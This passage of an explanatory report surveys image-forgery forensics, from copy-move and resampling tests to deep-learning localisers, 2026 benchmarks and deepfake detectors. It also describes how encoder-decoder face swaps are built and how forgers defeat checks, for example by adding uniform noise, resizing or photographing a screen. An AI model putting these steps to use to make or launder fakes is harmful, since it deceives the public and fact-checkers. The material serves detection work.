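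Comparing everything with everything takes too long. A picture of 512 × 512 pixels contains 255,025 overlapping blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, which makes about 32.5 billion pairs. Fridrich, Soukal and Lukáš (2003) avoided this by sorting the blocks so that similar ones end up next to each other. Popescu and Farid (2004), in *Exposing Digital Forgeries by Detecting Duplicated Image Regions*, used the same idea in these steps:

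1. Describe each block with fewer numbers, typically 32 instead of 64, by principal component analysis. This keeps the main differences between blocks and discards small variations caused by noise or compression.
2. Round these numbers and sort the blocks by them, as in a dictionary.
3. For blocks less than 100 places apart in the sorted list, record how far apart they are in the picture, horizontally and vertically.
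4. Keep only the offsets that at least 128 pairs share, and discard those shorter than 16 pixels.

The shared offset in step 4 is the main evidence of copying. Two blocks of water may look alike by chance, but hundreds of pairs separated by the same distance and direction suggest a copied patch. A copied square of 32 × 32 pixels contains 625 blocks, but one of 18 × 18 contains only 121, so these settings would miss it. The minimum distance prevents the program from reporting every plain wall, where neighbouring blocks are nearly identical.

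Popescu and Farid tested the method on 100 photographs in which they had copied a random square to another place. It found nearly all of the larger squares, but did worse on small ones and at low JPEG quality. Fridrich and colleagues also report that matching may still work after retouching and JPEG saving. But repeated windows or identical roof tiles can produce a false match, and the method may miss a copy that has been slightly rotated or enlarged.

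Changing the size of a pasted object leaves a different trace. If the editor doubled the width of the boat, the program had to fill in every second pixel, perhaps with the average of the pixels on either side. *Exposing digital forgeries by detecting traces of re-sampling* (Popescu and Farid, 2005) describes a way to search for such regular relationships between neighbouring pixels. If the boat has them and the street does not, someone probably resized or rotated the boat. The paper demonstrates the method on uncompressed and minimally compressed files, so it is less useful for a heavily compressed picture from a social network.

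### Light and perspective

The remaining tests examine the scene itself. A camera records every object in a photo under the same light and from the same position, but a boat pasted in from another photo keeps the lighting and viewpoint of that photo.

A matte surface is brightest where it faces the light and gets darker as it turns away. An examiner can use the shading around the hull to estimate where the light came from, then compare this with the shading on a parked car. Lukáš and colleagues point out that this test fails if both pictures were taken under similar light, or on a cloudy day when the light has no clear direction. Shiny surfaces don't follow the shading rule, so a wet fibreglass boat under rain clouds is a poor subject for the test.

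Shadows and reflections can be checked with a ruler. In a sunlit photo, lines drawn from points on shadows through the parts of the objects that cast them should all meet at one point, often well outside the frame. Lines joining objects to their reflections in still water should also meet at one point, or run parallel if the camera was level. If the lines for several houses fit this pattern but the line for a boat does not, the boat is suspect. Ripples and soft shadows make the lines uncertain. Using perspective is also difficult because the checker has to know which edges are parallel in the real scene.

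These tests depend heavily on who does them. Krawetz had also used shadows to argue that Hansen's photograph was a composite, and Farid and Connor called that part of the analysis "flawed in its logic and conclusions".

### How sharing removes traces

Few checkers receive the original file. FotoForensics describes a typical history in which someone resizes a picture and uploads it to Facebook, another person crops it and posts it elsewhere, and a third brightens it for Twitter. Each step alters the whole image. The table shows the likely effects on each trace.

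| Trace | Resizing | Recompression by a platform | Screenshot | Photograph of a screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | May remain | Often gone | Gone | Genuine notes from the second camera |
| Double compression | Gone, because the grid changes | Weak or gone | Gone if the screen scaled the picture | Gone |
| Error levels | Higher everywhere | Lower everywhere | Mostly those of the screenshot | Those of the new photograph |
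| Sensor pattern | No longer lines up | Weaker | No longer lines up if scaled | The second camera's pattern |
| Duplicated regions | Usually still similar | Small ones disappear first | Usually still similar | Less exact |
| Light and perspective | Remain | Remain while details are clear | Remain | Mostly remain |

The earlier example shows how recompression hides the boat. The street's coefficients fell in bins 0, 1, 3, 4 and 6, which correspond to the values 0, 5, 15, 20 and 30. If a platform then saves the picture with a coarse step of 18, these values fall in new bins 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the street no longer has empty bins for the boat to fill. A slight unevenness may remain, but many platforms also resize pictures, which shifts the 8 × 8 grid and removes that too.

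A screenshot records the picture as displayed, after the browser may have scaled it and changed its colours. FotoForensics advises against analysing screenshots because the results mostly reflect the screen and the capture software. Uploading a picture for analysis can also alter it. According to FotoForensics' *Frequently Asked Questions*, Apple's Mobile Safari browser strips out the metadata and recompresses a picture before uploading it, so the tests examine Safari's copy instead of the original.

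Photographing a screen gives an edited picture a new, consistent set of traces. If someone displays the edited flood picture on a monitor and photographs it, the second camera records the street and the boat together, so both have the same compression history and sensor pattern. The new file comes straight from a camera, and its metadata correctly gives the time of the new photograph. Interference between the camera's pixels and the monitor's may leave visible bands, which would show that the picture had been on a screen but not that the boat was false. FotoForensics makes the same point about a forged document that someone prints and photographs, describing the result as "a real photo of a fake document".

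A negative result is therefore informative only if the test could have found the edit in that copy. Lin and colleagues did not test their method on pictures from the web, because they could not tell whether the originals had been JPEGs or what had happened to them since. An editor who knows the tests can also evade them. Adding the same noise across the whole picture defeats one check for inconsistent noise, and resizing the finished picture hides the earlier resizing of the boat.

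A checker with a poor copy will usually learn more by looking for a better one. FotoForensics recommends reverse image search, which finds other copies online and may find a larger or uncropped one. If the search finds a copy of the Mill Street picture without the boat, the checker can compare the two directly, much as de Kam compared Hansen's JPEG with the raw file.

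## Finding edits with trained networks

Each test described so far detects one trace that a person worked out in advance, such as empty bins or a missing sensor pattern. A trained network can detect traces that nobody has described. Its developers train it on many edited photographs with the altered pixels marked, and it learns whatever patterns go with the marks. A checker can then run it on the suspect picture alone, without other photographs from the poster's phone, but its performance depends on how closely the Mill Street picture resembles the training examples.

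### Training masks and pixel-level scores

The network takes in a picture as a grid of colour values, sometimes with extra information such as its JPEG coefficients, and produces a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Each training picture comes with a mask of the altered pixels. A training program compares the network's numbers with the mask and slightly adjusts the network's weights, the millions of internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. It repeats this many times over all the training pictures.

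A new picture has no true mask, so the checker gets only the network's output, usually shown as a coloured heat map. Marking every pixel that scores above a threshold, often 0.5, turns the heat map into a predicted mask. Researchers can compare the predicted mask with the true one when they test the network on a benchmark.

Suppose the Mill Street picture has 1,000,000 pixels and the pasted boat covers 40,000 of them. A localiser marks 50,000 pixels, of which 30,000 belong to the boat. That gives 30,000 true positives (TP), 20,000 false positives (FP) and 10,000 false negatives (FN), the boat pixels it missed. The two usual scores are

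IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN) = 30,000 / 60,000 = 0.50

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 60,000 / 90,000 = 0.67.

IoU (intersection over union) is the area where the two masks overlap divided by the area that either covers. For a single picture, F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so partly overlapping masks get a higher F1 than IoU, and an F1 from one paper is not directly comparable with an IoU from another.

Plain accuracy is also a poor guide here, because the localiser in the example labels about 97 percent of the pixels correctly, but a completely black mask would get about 96 percent right. Marking every pixel as edited would give an IoU of 0.04, the boat's share of the picture, which is a useful baseline for judging low scores. F1 and IoU can only be measured on edited pictures, so a localiser can score well on both and still mark areas in many genuine photographs.

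### Early networks: self-consistency and scripted Photoshop

In the late 2010s, no large collection of hand-edited photographs with masks marking the edited areas existed. Huh, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Fighting Fake News*, avoided the problem by training only on unedited photographs, using 400,000 from Flickr. Their network takes two image squares, each 128 pixels wide, and estimates whether their source photographs have the same value in each of 80 metadata fields, such as the make of the lens. It also estimates whether both squares have had the same recompression, blurring and resizing. A second, smaller network turns these 83 estimates into the probability that both squares come from the same photograph.

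The program compares up to 625 squares of a picture with one another. If a boat has been pasted into a street scene, squares from the boat should match each other but not the street. The comparison is symmetrical, so it does not show which group was pasted in, and the researchers assumed it was the smaller one.

The method reached an F1 of 0.88 on Columbia, a set of 180 fairly simple splices, and 0.52 on 94 harder ones. The best of three hand-designed methods scored 0.57 and 0.34. All of these scores are somewhat higher than they would be in practice, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each picture, which requires the true mask. The network often missed small splices and wrongly marked overexposed skies. It also could not reliably find regions copied within one photograph, since both regions have the same metadata.

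In *Detecting Photoshopped Faces by Scripting Photoshop*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) created their own edited photographs to train networks. They wrote a script that operated Face-Aware Liquify, a Photoshop tool that reshapes a face by moving its pixels, for example by widening the nose or lifting the corners of the mouth. The script applied six random changes to each of more than 150,000 photographs. The researchers trained one network to detect whether a face had been warped and another to estimate how far each pixel had moved. The second network's estimates allowed the program to reverse the warp and approximate the original face.

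The table gives the accuracy of two versions of the first network on sets of pictures, half edited and half genuine. The researchers trained the second version on smaller pictures with varied compression, resizing and colour changes.

| Test pictures | High-resolution network | Lower-resolution network, varied training |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted edits | 97.1% | 93.7% |
| Edits by a professional artist | 90.0% | 83.0% |
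| The artist's edits after upload to Facebook | 55.0% | 67.0% |

People who saw an edited face next to the original picked out the edited one only 53.5 percent of the time for scripted edits and 71.1 percent for the artist's. The high-resolution network was right on 98 percent of the artist's pairs, so part of its drop from 97 to 90 percent in the table probably comes from a threshold that didn't fit the artist's edits. The loss after Facebook's processing is more serious, because the network that did best on clean files was close to guessing on the copies a fact-checker would find. Accuracy also fell to 64 percent when the artist used Photoshop's general Liquify brush, which the training script had not covered.

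### CAT-Net and TruFor

Later localisers combined training with older forensic knowledge. CAT-Net (short for "compression artifact tracing network"), which Kwon and colleagues presented in 2021, uses the file's JPEG coefficients as well as the colours, so it can learn double-compression patterns like the empty bins in the Mill Street example. TruFor, which Guillaro and colleagues presented in 2023, combines the colours with a map of the picture's noise. It produces a heat map, a score for the whole picture, and a second map showing where the heat map is likely to be wrong.

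Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Model the Artifacts Explicitly?*, class both as methods that add hand-designed features to those the network learns. They argue that hand-designed features are too rigid and make it harder for a network to handle new kinds of edit.

TruFor's results vary widely between test sets. *Hypothesis-Evidence Interaction for Localizing Open-Ended Image Forgeries* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that TruFor had an F1 of 0.82 on CASIAv1, an older set of conventional edits, but 0.38 on AutoSplice, where a generative model made the changes. The kind of edit can't be the whole reason, because TruFor scored only 0.35 on NIST16, another conventional set.

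### When a generative editor redraws the picture

Early generative edits resembled pasting. In inpainting, the user marks a region and the model fills it in, so the program can leave the other pixels unchanged. Current editors often need only an instruction, such as "add a rowing boat in front of the bakery". The model then generates a whole new picture that looks like the old one with a boat in it. It redraws even the bakery's windows, though they may look unchanged. There may be no boundary between camera pixels and generated pixels for a localiser to find. The street also no longer has the phone's noise or compression, so the localiser can't compare them with the boat's.

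Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Edit*, tested detectors on photographs that Nano-Banana, Google's image editor, had changed according to written instructions. They first tested existing detectors with the weights their developers had published. No detector had an AUC above 0.58. TruFor flagged 15 percent of the edited pictures and 18 percent of the genuine ones.

The researchers then trained TruFor and two other forensic detectors, MVSS-Net and PIM, further on 10,000 of these edits and their originals. The AUC rose to between 0.99 and 1.00. To find out what the detectors had learned, they made several versions of 630 edits, gave them all the same resizing and compression, and measured how well a detector separated each version from the original photograph:

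| Version compared with the original | Retrained TruFor (AUC) | Retrained MVSS-Net (AUC) | TruFor as released (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The editor's full output | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.486 |
| The same output with the original content copied back over the edit | 0.824 | 0.985 | 0.521 |
| The original photograph with only the edited patch pasted in | 0.719 | 0.921 | 0.504 |
| The original with a recompressed patch of itself pasted in (a control) | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.497 |

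The second row corresponds to a redrawn photograph of Mill Street with the boat taken out again, and the third to the original photograph with only the boat added. The detectors found the second more easily, even though it shows nothing false, because they were mostly responding to a trace that Nano-Banana, Google's editor, leaves across the whole picture. Nano-Banana also adds a SynthID watermark, and Nguyen and colleagues could not determine whether the trace came from the watermark, the redrawing or both.

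Learning to detect the traces of one editor helps little in detecting another's edits. The researchers gave a different model, Qwen-Image-Edit, the same photographs and editing instructions. The retrained TruFor's AUC was 0.94 on the Nano-Banana versions and 0.41 on the Qwen versions, slightly worse than guessing. The other two detectors' AUCs fell to about 0.70.

### Benchmarks from 2026

Four other collections from 2026 show how widely these problems occur. *LocateEdit-Bench* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Impostor* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) test localisation. *DailyBench* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests verdicts on whole pictures, some edited and some wholly generated. *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?* (Zhuang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection called PAPE to compare edits that look normal with edits that look absurd.

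| Collection | Size | Editors | Methods as released | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocateEdit-Bench | 231,000 edited images | 4 | Not tested | F1 0.76 to 0.87 |
| Impostor | 100,000 edited images | 7 | IoU 0.06 to 0.18 | IoU 0.50 to 0.79 |
| DailyBench | 140,000 edited or generated images | 6 for the edits | 50% to 71% balanced accuracy on edits | 52% to 63% on edits |
| PAPE | 95,494 edited images | 4 | IoU 0.02 to 0.27 on normal-looking edits | Not tested |

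Impostor gives the clearest comparison of released and retrained networks. The older designs failed as published but recovered with new training examples. Its pictures were made with seven editors, including Nano Banana Pro, Qwen-Image-Edit and FLUX.1 Kontext, and two people had to accept each one as a natural photograph before it entered the set. With released weights, MVSS-Net had an IoU of 0.07 and NFA-ViT, a more recent localiser, had 0.18. After training on Impostor, they reached 0.50 and 0.68, while CAT-Net reached 0.63 and TruFor 0.51. The researchers' own network, PANet, had the best result, 0.79.

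That recovery did not always carry over to other collections. The TruFor model trained on Impostor had an IoU of only 0.17 on AutoSplice. Even light compression lowered scores substantially. PANet's average over five collections fell from 0.60 to 0.49 when the researchers resaved the pictures as JPEGs of quality 95, and to 0.38 at quality 85.

LocateEdit-Bench contains images in which Qwen-Image-Edit, FLUX.1 Kontext, Step1X-Edit or BAGEL added, replaced or altered objects. Wu and colleagues trained all eight networks they compared on these images, so the good scores show that the designs can learn to find such edits, but not how well the published versions would do. When they trained the networks on one editor's images and tested them on the others', scores dropped substantially, and BAGEL's edits were usually the hardest to find.

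The best network in that comparison was SegFormer, a general object-outlining tool with no forensic features. Wu and colleagues conclude that finding these edits requires an understanding of the scene. SegFormer may instead have done well because their "true" masks came from SAM 3, a program that outlines whichever object a prompt names. A network that is good at outlining objects would match such masks well, and changes that the editor made elsewhere in the picture would count as unaltered.

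The edited pictures in DailyBench come from six editors, including Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image 2. Jiang and colleagues tested 17 detectors, including one of their own. They reported balanced accuracy, which averages the share of genuine pictures and the share of fake pictures that a detector labels correctly, so guessing scores 50 percent. The best detector, PROBE, averaged 71 percent on the edits. ForgeLens reached 93 percent on GPT-Image 2's edits but only 50 to 53 percent on those from the other five editors.

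Retraining helped much less here, probably because the new training images were all wholly generated by a single model, Qwen-Image. A detector called LTD rose from 56 to 93 percent on wholly generated images but only from 53 to 61 percent on edits. OmniAID fell from 64 to 52 percent on edits. Jiang and colleagues did not retrain the detectors on edited images, so DailyBench does not show whether the detectors could recover as Impostor's localisers did.

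PAPE tests whether localisers find edits partly because the result looks odd. For each of 6,500 photographs, an editing model replaced the same object twice, once with something ordinary and once with something impossible, such as a cat with an extra head. Zhuang and colleagues used Qwen-Image-Edit, FireRed-Image-Edit, LongCat-Image-Edit and FLUX.2 to make the edits, and ran nine localisers without retraining them. Averaged over the editing models, the localisers had a lower IoU on the ordinary replacements in 26 of 27 comparisons. The difference remained when they kept only pairs with similar amounts of pixel change or similar edited areas.

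A human review of 500 pairs supports this interpretation. Reviewers could see the intended oddity in 372 pairs, and on those all nine localisers did better on the odd edit than on the ordinary one. In the other 128, the supposedly impossible object looked normal, and six of the nine localisers did better on the ordinary edit.

Still, the networks did poorly on both ordinary and odd edits, and the difference between the two is small by comparison. On one of PAPE's three sets of photographs, CAT-Net scored 0.054 on ordinary edits and 0.051 on odd ones, and TruFor scored 0.070 and 0.094. Poor masks can't explain the low scores, since the reviewers rated about nine in ten masks at 4 or 5 out of 5. TextIn, a commercial service, also scored low on the 500 reviewed pairs, with 0.072 and 0.122.

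### Reading a heat map

A bright patch on the Mill Street heat map shows the checker where to look next. If it follows the outline of the boat, the checker can run the older compression or noise tests on the same region and look for an earlier copy of the picture, which might show the street without a boat. If the patch covers white sky or glare on the water, it is weaker evidence of an edit, because Huh and colleagues' network also made mistakes on such areas in genuine photographs.

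Strange but genuine scenes can also produce bright patches. Zhuang and colleagues ran their nine localisers on 500 unedited photographs in which perspective or an obstructed view made something look impossible, such as a person who seems far too large. Depending on the localiser, 1.8 to 100 percent of the pictures had at least one marked pixel, and the marked area averaged 0.4 to 12 percent of the picture. A few scattered marks are therefore very weak evidence of editing. Before relying on a localiser, a checker can run it on genuine photographs of similar scenes, saved from the same platform, to see how much it normally marks.

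A heat map that marks the whole frame may reflect a trace left by the editing software without locating the edit. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small model that takes pictures and writes text to give a verdict and draw boxes around the changes. In 65 percent of the edited pictures it flagged, its box covered the entire image. Such a box may correctly indicate that software redrew the picture, but it doesn't show whether a boat, the water or only the colour of the sky changed.

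As with the older tests, a negative result means little unless the method could have found the edit. If a picture comes from a social network and may have been edited with an unknown tool, a map that shows no edits hardly changes the odds that the picture was edited.

### Detectors that explain their verdicts

Some newer detectors write a sentence or two about what looks wrong. This seems more useful than a coloured patch, but the detectors that do it often cannot find the edits. On Nguyen and colleagues' pictures, three of these detectors, SIDA, FakeShield and So-Fake-R1, had AUCs of 0.58, 0.49 and 0.51, and SIDA flagged only 3.4 percent of the edits. In PAPE, SIDA's IoU on ordinary edits was about 0.03, while ForgeryTalker, which also explains its findings, reached 0.13 to 0.19.

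Even the explanations used for training can be unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues gave one model the original photograph and had it write claims about each edit. A second model, given only the edited picture, discarded any claims it could not confirm. Human reviewers then rated 82 percent of a sample usable, but only 19 percent fully acceptable. The most common problem was too much detail about texture, lighting, perspective or edges.

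The researchers next tested whether a model's verdict depends on the evidence it cites. They trained a version that wrote its reasons first, each pointing to a box in the picture, and then its verdict. When the model called a picture edited, they painted over the cited region and ran the model again. This reversed 77 percent of its verdicts on edited pictures, compared with 37 percent for a random region of the same shape, so the cited region did influence the verdict.

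But painting over the cited region also reversed the verdict for 68 percent of the genuine photographs that the model had wrongly called edited, compared with 37 percent for a random region. The model therefore depended on its evidence even when there was no edit to find. When the researchers gave it the reasons it had written for a different picture, its verdict followed those reasons every time. Its AUC was also only 0.53, barely better than guessing, while the version that gave only a verdict and boxes reached 0.93.

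Putting the verdict first and giving it more weight in training raised the AUC to 0.87, but this version detected only 28 percent of the edits at its normal threshold. Because it writes its explanation after the verdict, it cannot have used that text to reach the verdict.

The most useful explanations are therefore those a person can check without trusting the model. If a detector reports that the boat has no reflection, a person can look at the water and compare it with the reflections of the houses. They can't check a remark that the hull's texture is "unnaturally smooth" in the same way, and that description would fit a real fibreglass boat just as well.

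## Recognising face swaps and wholly generated images

A forensic tool can look for a face swap by comparing the face with the rest of the picture, which came from a camera. A wholly generated picture has no camera pixels, so a detector has to recognise marks that the generator leaves across the whole image.

### Making a face swap and the traces it leaves

Suppose a video shows the mayor of Aldermere ordering residents out of their homes. An actor recorded the speech, and a program put the mayor's face over the actor's. Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020), in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, describe the method behind most public face swaps at the time:

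1. A program finds the face in each frame of both people's videos, rotates and scales it so that the eyes and nose are always in the same place, and crops it to a small square, typically 256 pixels wide.
2. A network learns to compress and rebuild these squares. It has one encoder, which reduces any face to a set of numbers, and two decoders, one for the actor and one for the mayor. Because both people share the encoder, its numbers come to describe things like pose and lighting, while each decoder learns one person's features.
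3. The program encodes the actor's face and gives the numbers to the mayor's decoder, which produces the mayor's face in the actor's pose.
4. The program resizes this face, lays it over the actor's in the original frame and blends the edge.

The last step can leave a visible boundary because the new face and the skin around it may differ in colour, brightness and noise. If the pasted area stops at the eyebrows, the actor's own brows may show above the mayor's. Blending the whole face hides the boundary but mixes the two people into an "average" face, so Dolhansky and colleagues blended only a narrow band around the edge.

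Low resolution is another clue to a face swap. Some face-swap models produced faces only 128 pixels wide. In a close-up where the face fills 512 pixels, the program enlarges it fourfold, which makes it blurrier than the hair and collar. A simple sharpening filter made the swaps look much better to viewers, but the enlargement may still leave the resampling trace that Popescu and Farid looked for in resized objects.

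The program also makes each frame separately. Small errors in alignment make the face jitter against the head, which Dolhansky and colleagues call a usual sign of a face swap. One of their other methods produced convincing stills but obvious jumps in motion, so a detector that examines single frames could miss what a viewer notices when the video plays. A checker should watch the mayor's video at normal speed and then step through it, especially where the head turns sharply or glasses cross the edge of the face, because the encoder-decoder method was weakest there.

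Checking whether the lips match the sound can mislead. In a plain face swap, the mouth follows the actor's movements, so it matches the actor's voice. A mismatch is more likely if someone replaced the soundtrack or used a lip-sync model, which redraws the mouth to fit new words. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, relied heavily on this cue when they labelled videos by hand, but their labellers sometimes confused lip-synced videos with dubbed ones. Dubbing causes a mismatch even though nobody has altered the picture. The check also misses good lip-syncs, because the fake mouth matches the sound.

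Xu's *Deepfake Face Detection from GAN to Diffusion Model* describes two detectors that look for the edge where a swapped face was blended into a picture. Face X-ray marks the boundary where pixels from two pictures meet. Self-Blended Images creates its own training examples by blending genuine photographs with altered versions of themselves, so the network learns to recognise blending without examples from any particular face-swapping program. Neither is suited to a wholly generated face, which has no such boundary.

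### FaceForensics++ and the effect of compression

Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019), in *FaceForensics++*, built the video collection that many detectors of altered faces still train on. They took 1,000 YouTube videos of people facing the camera and altered each with three programs. DeepFakes and FaceSwap replaced the face, while Face2Face kept it but gave it someone else's expressions. A later version added a fourth program, NeuralTextures.

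The researchers saved the videos with no, light or heavy compression, then trained several networks to judge single frames. XceptionNet, a general image classifier, did best. The table shows its accuracy when given only the face and when given the whole frame. It also shows the results for an older method based on hand-designed noise statistics, and for 143 people, mostly computer science students, who saw each picture for two to six seconds.

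| | Uncompressed | Light compression | Heavy compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| XceptionNet, face only | 99.4% | 97.5% | 85.5% |
| XceptionNet, whole frame | 83.5% | 80.6% | 75.6% |
| Hand-designed statistics | 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.4% |
| People | 72% | 71% | 61% |

The hand-designed method was nearly perfect on clean files but worse than people on heavily compressed ones. XceptionNet was much more accurate on those, but only when the test pictures resembled its training data. Rössler and colleagues also made a hidden test from 700 new videos. They resized and compressed the videos in undisclosed ways and chose one difficult frame from each. XceptionNet's accuracy fell to 78.3 percent. The fakes came from the same three programs, so the processing and the choice of frames were enough to cause the drop.

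### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

Facebook and its partners ran a much larger test between December 2019 and March 2020. They paid actors to appear in the videos and gave entrants 119,154 ten-second clips for training, about 100,000 of which contained face swaps. According to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), 2,114 participants competed for $1 million in prizes and submitted more than 35,000 models.

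Entrants could check their progress on a public test of 4,000 clips. The final ranking depended on 10,000 clips they never saw, half of them fake. Half of the 10,000 showed actors and the rest came from the internet. The organisers also added distractions such as moving text, changed frame rates and the dog-face filter familiar from social media.

The best model on the public test was right 82.56 percent of the time. On the hidden clips, the winning model, by Selim Seferbekov, was right 65.18 percent of the time. It had ranked fourth on the public test and the runner-up had ranked 37th, so the public leaderboard was a poor guide to which detector would do best on new material.

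The contest ranked models by log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. The score is the average of −ln(*p*) over all clips, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so lower is better. A program that always answers 0.5 scores −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. Seferbekov's model scored 0.20 on the actors' clips but 0.66 on the internet clips, barely better than that program. The third-placed entry scored 0.70 on the internet clips, slightly worse than the program.

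Dolhansky and colleagues are more optimistic, with some reason. The best AUC on the internet clips was 0.734, so the models did tend to score fakes higher than genuine videos. The probabilities they produced were less reliable. A newsroom could have used such a model to decide which videos to examine first, but not to announce that a video was 90 percent likely to be fake.

### Regular patterns in generated pictures

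Many image generators build a picture from a small grid of numbers, which they double in size several times. This upsampling can leave a regular trace. For example, the small grid might store a flat grey area as 100, 100, 100. A common type of layer spreads each old value over three neighbouring new pixels with weights such as 0.5, 1 and 0.5. Every second new pixel receives 100 from one old value, and each pixel in between receives 50 from each of two, so the row stays at 100. But the network learns its weights during training, and they may not balance exactly. With weights of 0.5, 0.98 and 0.5, the row becomes 100, 98, 100, 98.

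This ripple is invisible to the eye, but it repeats every two pixels. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, and its spectrum shows how strong each wave is. The spectrum of a photograph usually fades fairly smoothly from broad shapes to fine detail, whereas a regular ripple adds a bright dot at one frequency. When the network doubles the grid again, the old ripple stretches to four pixels, and the new layer may add another ripple that repeats every two. The spectrum then has several dots at regular intervals.

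In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) looked for these patterns in pictures from 11 generators. They subtracted a blurred copy from each picture to remove the broad shapes, then averaged the spectra of up to 2,000 pictures per generator. The average spectra of the genuine sets looked much alike, while most of those from the generated sets had dots or lines. Face swaps had no obvious pattern, perhaps because the swapping program had resized, blended and compressed the faces.

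The researchers also tested whether a detector trained on images from one generator could recognise images from others. They trained a standard image classifier on 720,000 pictures, half genuine and half from ProGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN is a generator trained to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. They scored the classifier by average precision, which, like AUC, depends on how well it ranks the pictures. On their tests, chance was 50 percent and a perfect score was 100 percent.

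The version of the detector used for later tests averaged 92.6 percent over the 11 generators, ten of which it had not been trained on. It scored 99.6 on StyleGAN and 84.5 on BigGAN. StyleGAN2 came out after the paper was first written, and the detector scored 99.1 on it without any changes. The detector probably used more than the dots in the spectrum, since ProGAN's images have few of them and it still ranked those images perfectly after blurring.

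Much of this success came from blurring and compressing training pictures at random. Doing this to half of them raised the score on GauGAN, another generator, from 67.0 to 98.1, even though the test pictures had no added blur or compression. But it cut the score on face swaps from 98.2 to 66.3. Blurring and compressing only one picture in ten gave scores of 89.0 on face swaps and 89.5 on GauGAN.

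Wang and colleagues meant the "for now" in their title as a warning. They expected the method to carry over to generators with similar building blocks, as it did with StyleGAN2, but they pointed out that someone who needs only one convincing fake can generate many and post one that passes the detector. Their detector also did no better than chance on photographs of faces warped in Photoshop.

Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, then replaced GANs as the usual way to generate images. Many diffusion systems, including Stable Diffusion, still enlarge a small grid into the finished picture at the end, so Xu's claim that diffusion models avoid the checkerboard patterns of GANs is probably too sweeping. But the traces have changed enough to make older detectors less reliable. NPR, a detector designed around upsampling traces, had an AUC of 0.98 on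 its original test images and 0.53 on those that Chandra and colleagues collected in 2024. That drop reflects differences in content, editing and sharing as well as newer generators.

### Detectors built on general-purpose features

A detector trained on one generator's pictures may recognise only the traces that generator leaves. Some researchers therefore start with a large model already trained on images for another purpose. CLIP, for example, was trained to match pictures to their captions. It turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features, and a detector called UFD adds a single trained layer that uses these features to separate genuine pictures from generated ones. Researchers hope that features learned from millions of varied pictures will still be useful when a new generator appears.

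A detector can also use these features to score well on a test without finding any signs of forgery. If the genuine pictures in a collection are mostly news photographs and the fakes mostly studio portraits, it can tell many of them apart by recognising portraits. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) uses general features to measure how much of a benchmark a program can solve without any forensic understanding. It cites an analysis that attributes much of the field's apparent progress to such shortcuts.

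Vision-language models, which answer in words about pictures, can also use the content of the scene. In one example from Chrysidis and colleagues, three specialised detectors missed a clean-looking image of the pope with a rainbow flag, but the vision-language models called it AI-generated, presumably because the scene was implausible. The specialised detectors correctly identified a generated picture of Joe Biden in an ordinary setting, which the vision-language models missed. A generated picture of a flooded street would be more like the Biden picture, since a flood is plausible.

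### Tests on material found online

Chandra and colleagues collected 45 hours of video and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024. Most came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free detection service first for journalists and later for the public, or from posts with Community Notes on X. Seven people labelled them by tracing original sources, reading fact checks and looking for signs of AI. A review of a tenth of the labels found disagreement on 6.6 percent of videos and 9 percent of images, so the researchers estimated that a good detector should be right at least 90 percent of the time.

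None of the detectors reached that level. The table compares the published versions of six open-source detectors on their original test data and on the 2024 material. The last column gives each detector's AUC on 40 percent of the 2024 material after further training on the other 60 percent.

| Detector | Medium | Original tests (AUC) | 2024 material (AUC) | After further training (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
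| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| FTCN | Video | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Styleflow | Video | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| UFD | Image | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| DistilDIRE | Image | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| NPR | Image | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Chandra and colleagues give the drop as 50 percent for video and 45 percent for images, although the individual video scores they list work out to about 41 percent. These percentages understate the loss because random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a detector whose AUC falls by half from 1.0 is no better than chance.

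Commercial detectors did better. The most accurate video detector was right 78 percent of the time, and the most accurate image detector was right 82 percent of the time. The image detector missed 29 percent of the fakes, but 99 percent of the images it flagged were fake. Contracts prevented the researchers from naming the products. *VendorBench-100* (2026), which compares named commercial detectors with other kinds, notes that such results are well below the figures vendors advertise.

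Video detectors did worse when only some of the faces were fake, or when someone had altered an object or the setting instead of a face. Even after further training, the image detectors were less accurate on pictures with text across them. This is a serious weakness in practice because most of the images in Dufour and colleagues' survey carried text.

The collection also leaves out much of what a checker sees. Chandra and colleagues removed every image and video without a realistic face, so a generated picture of Mill Street under water would not have been in the test. Some of the detectors cannot process a file unless they find a face in it.

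### Falling detection rates on X, 2023 to 2025

Chrysidis and colleagues tested detectors on a broader range of pictures. From their collection of posts on X they took the 10,866 images from 2023 to 2025 labelled AI-generated. They added an equal number of miscaptioned ones, which served as the genuine images. They used three specialised detectors and three vision-language models, all without further training:

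| Detector | Type | Detection rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAI | Specialised, frequency spectrum | 41.5% | 24.7% | 58.3% |
| RINE | Specialised, general image features | 52.8% | 30.5% | 61.0% |
| BFree | Specialised, training designed to reduce bias | 52.7% | 27.8% | 62.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Vision-language | 70.2% | 31.0% | 69.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Vision-language | 52.3% | 21.2% | 65.5% |
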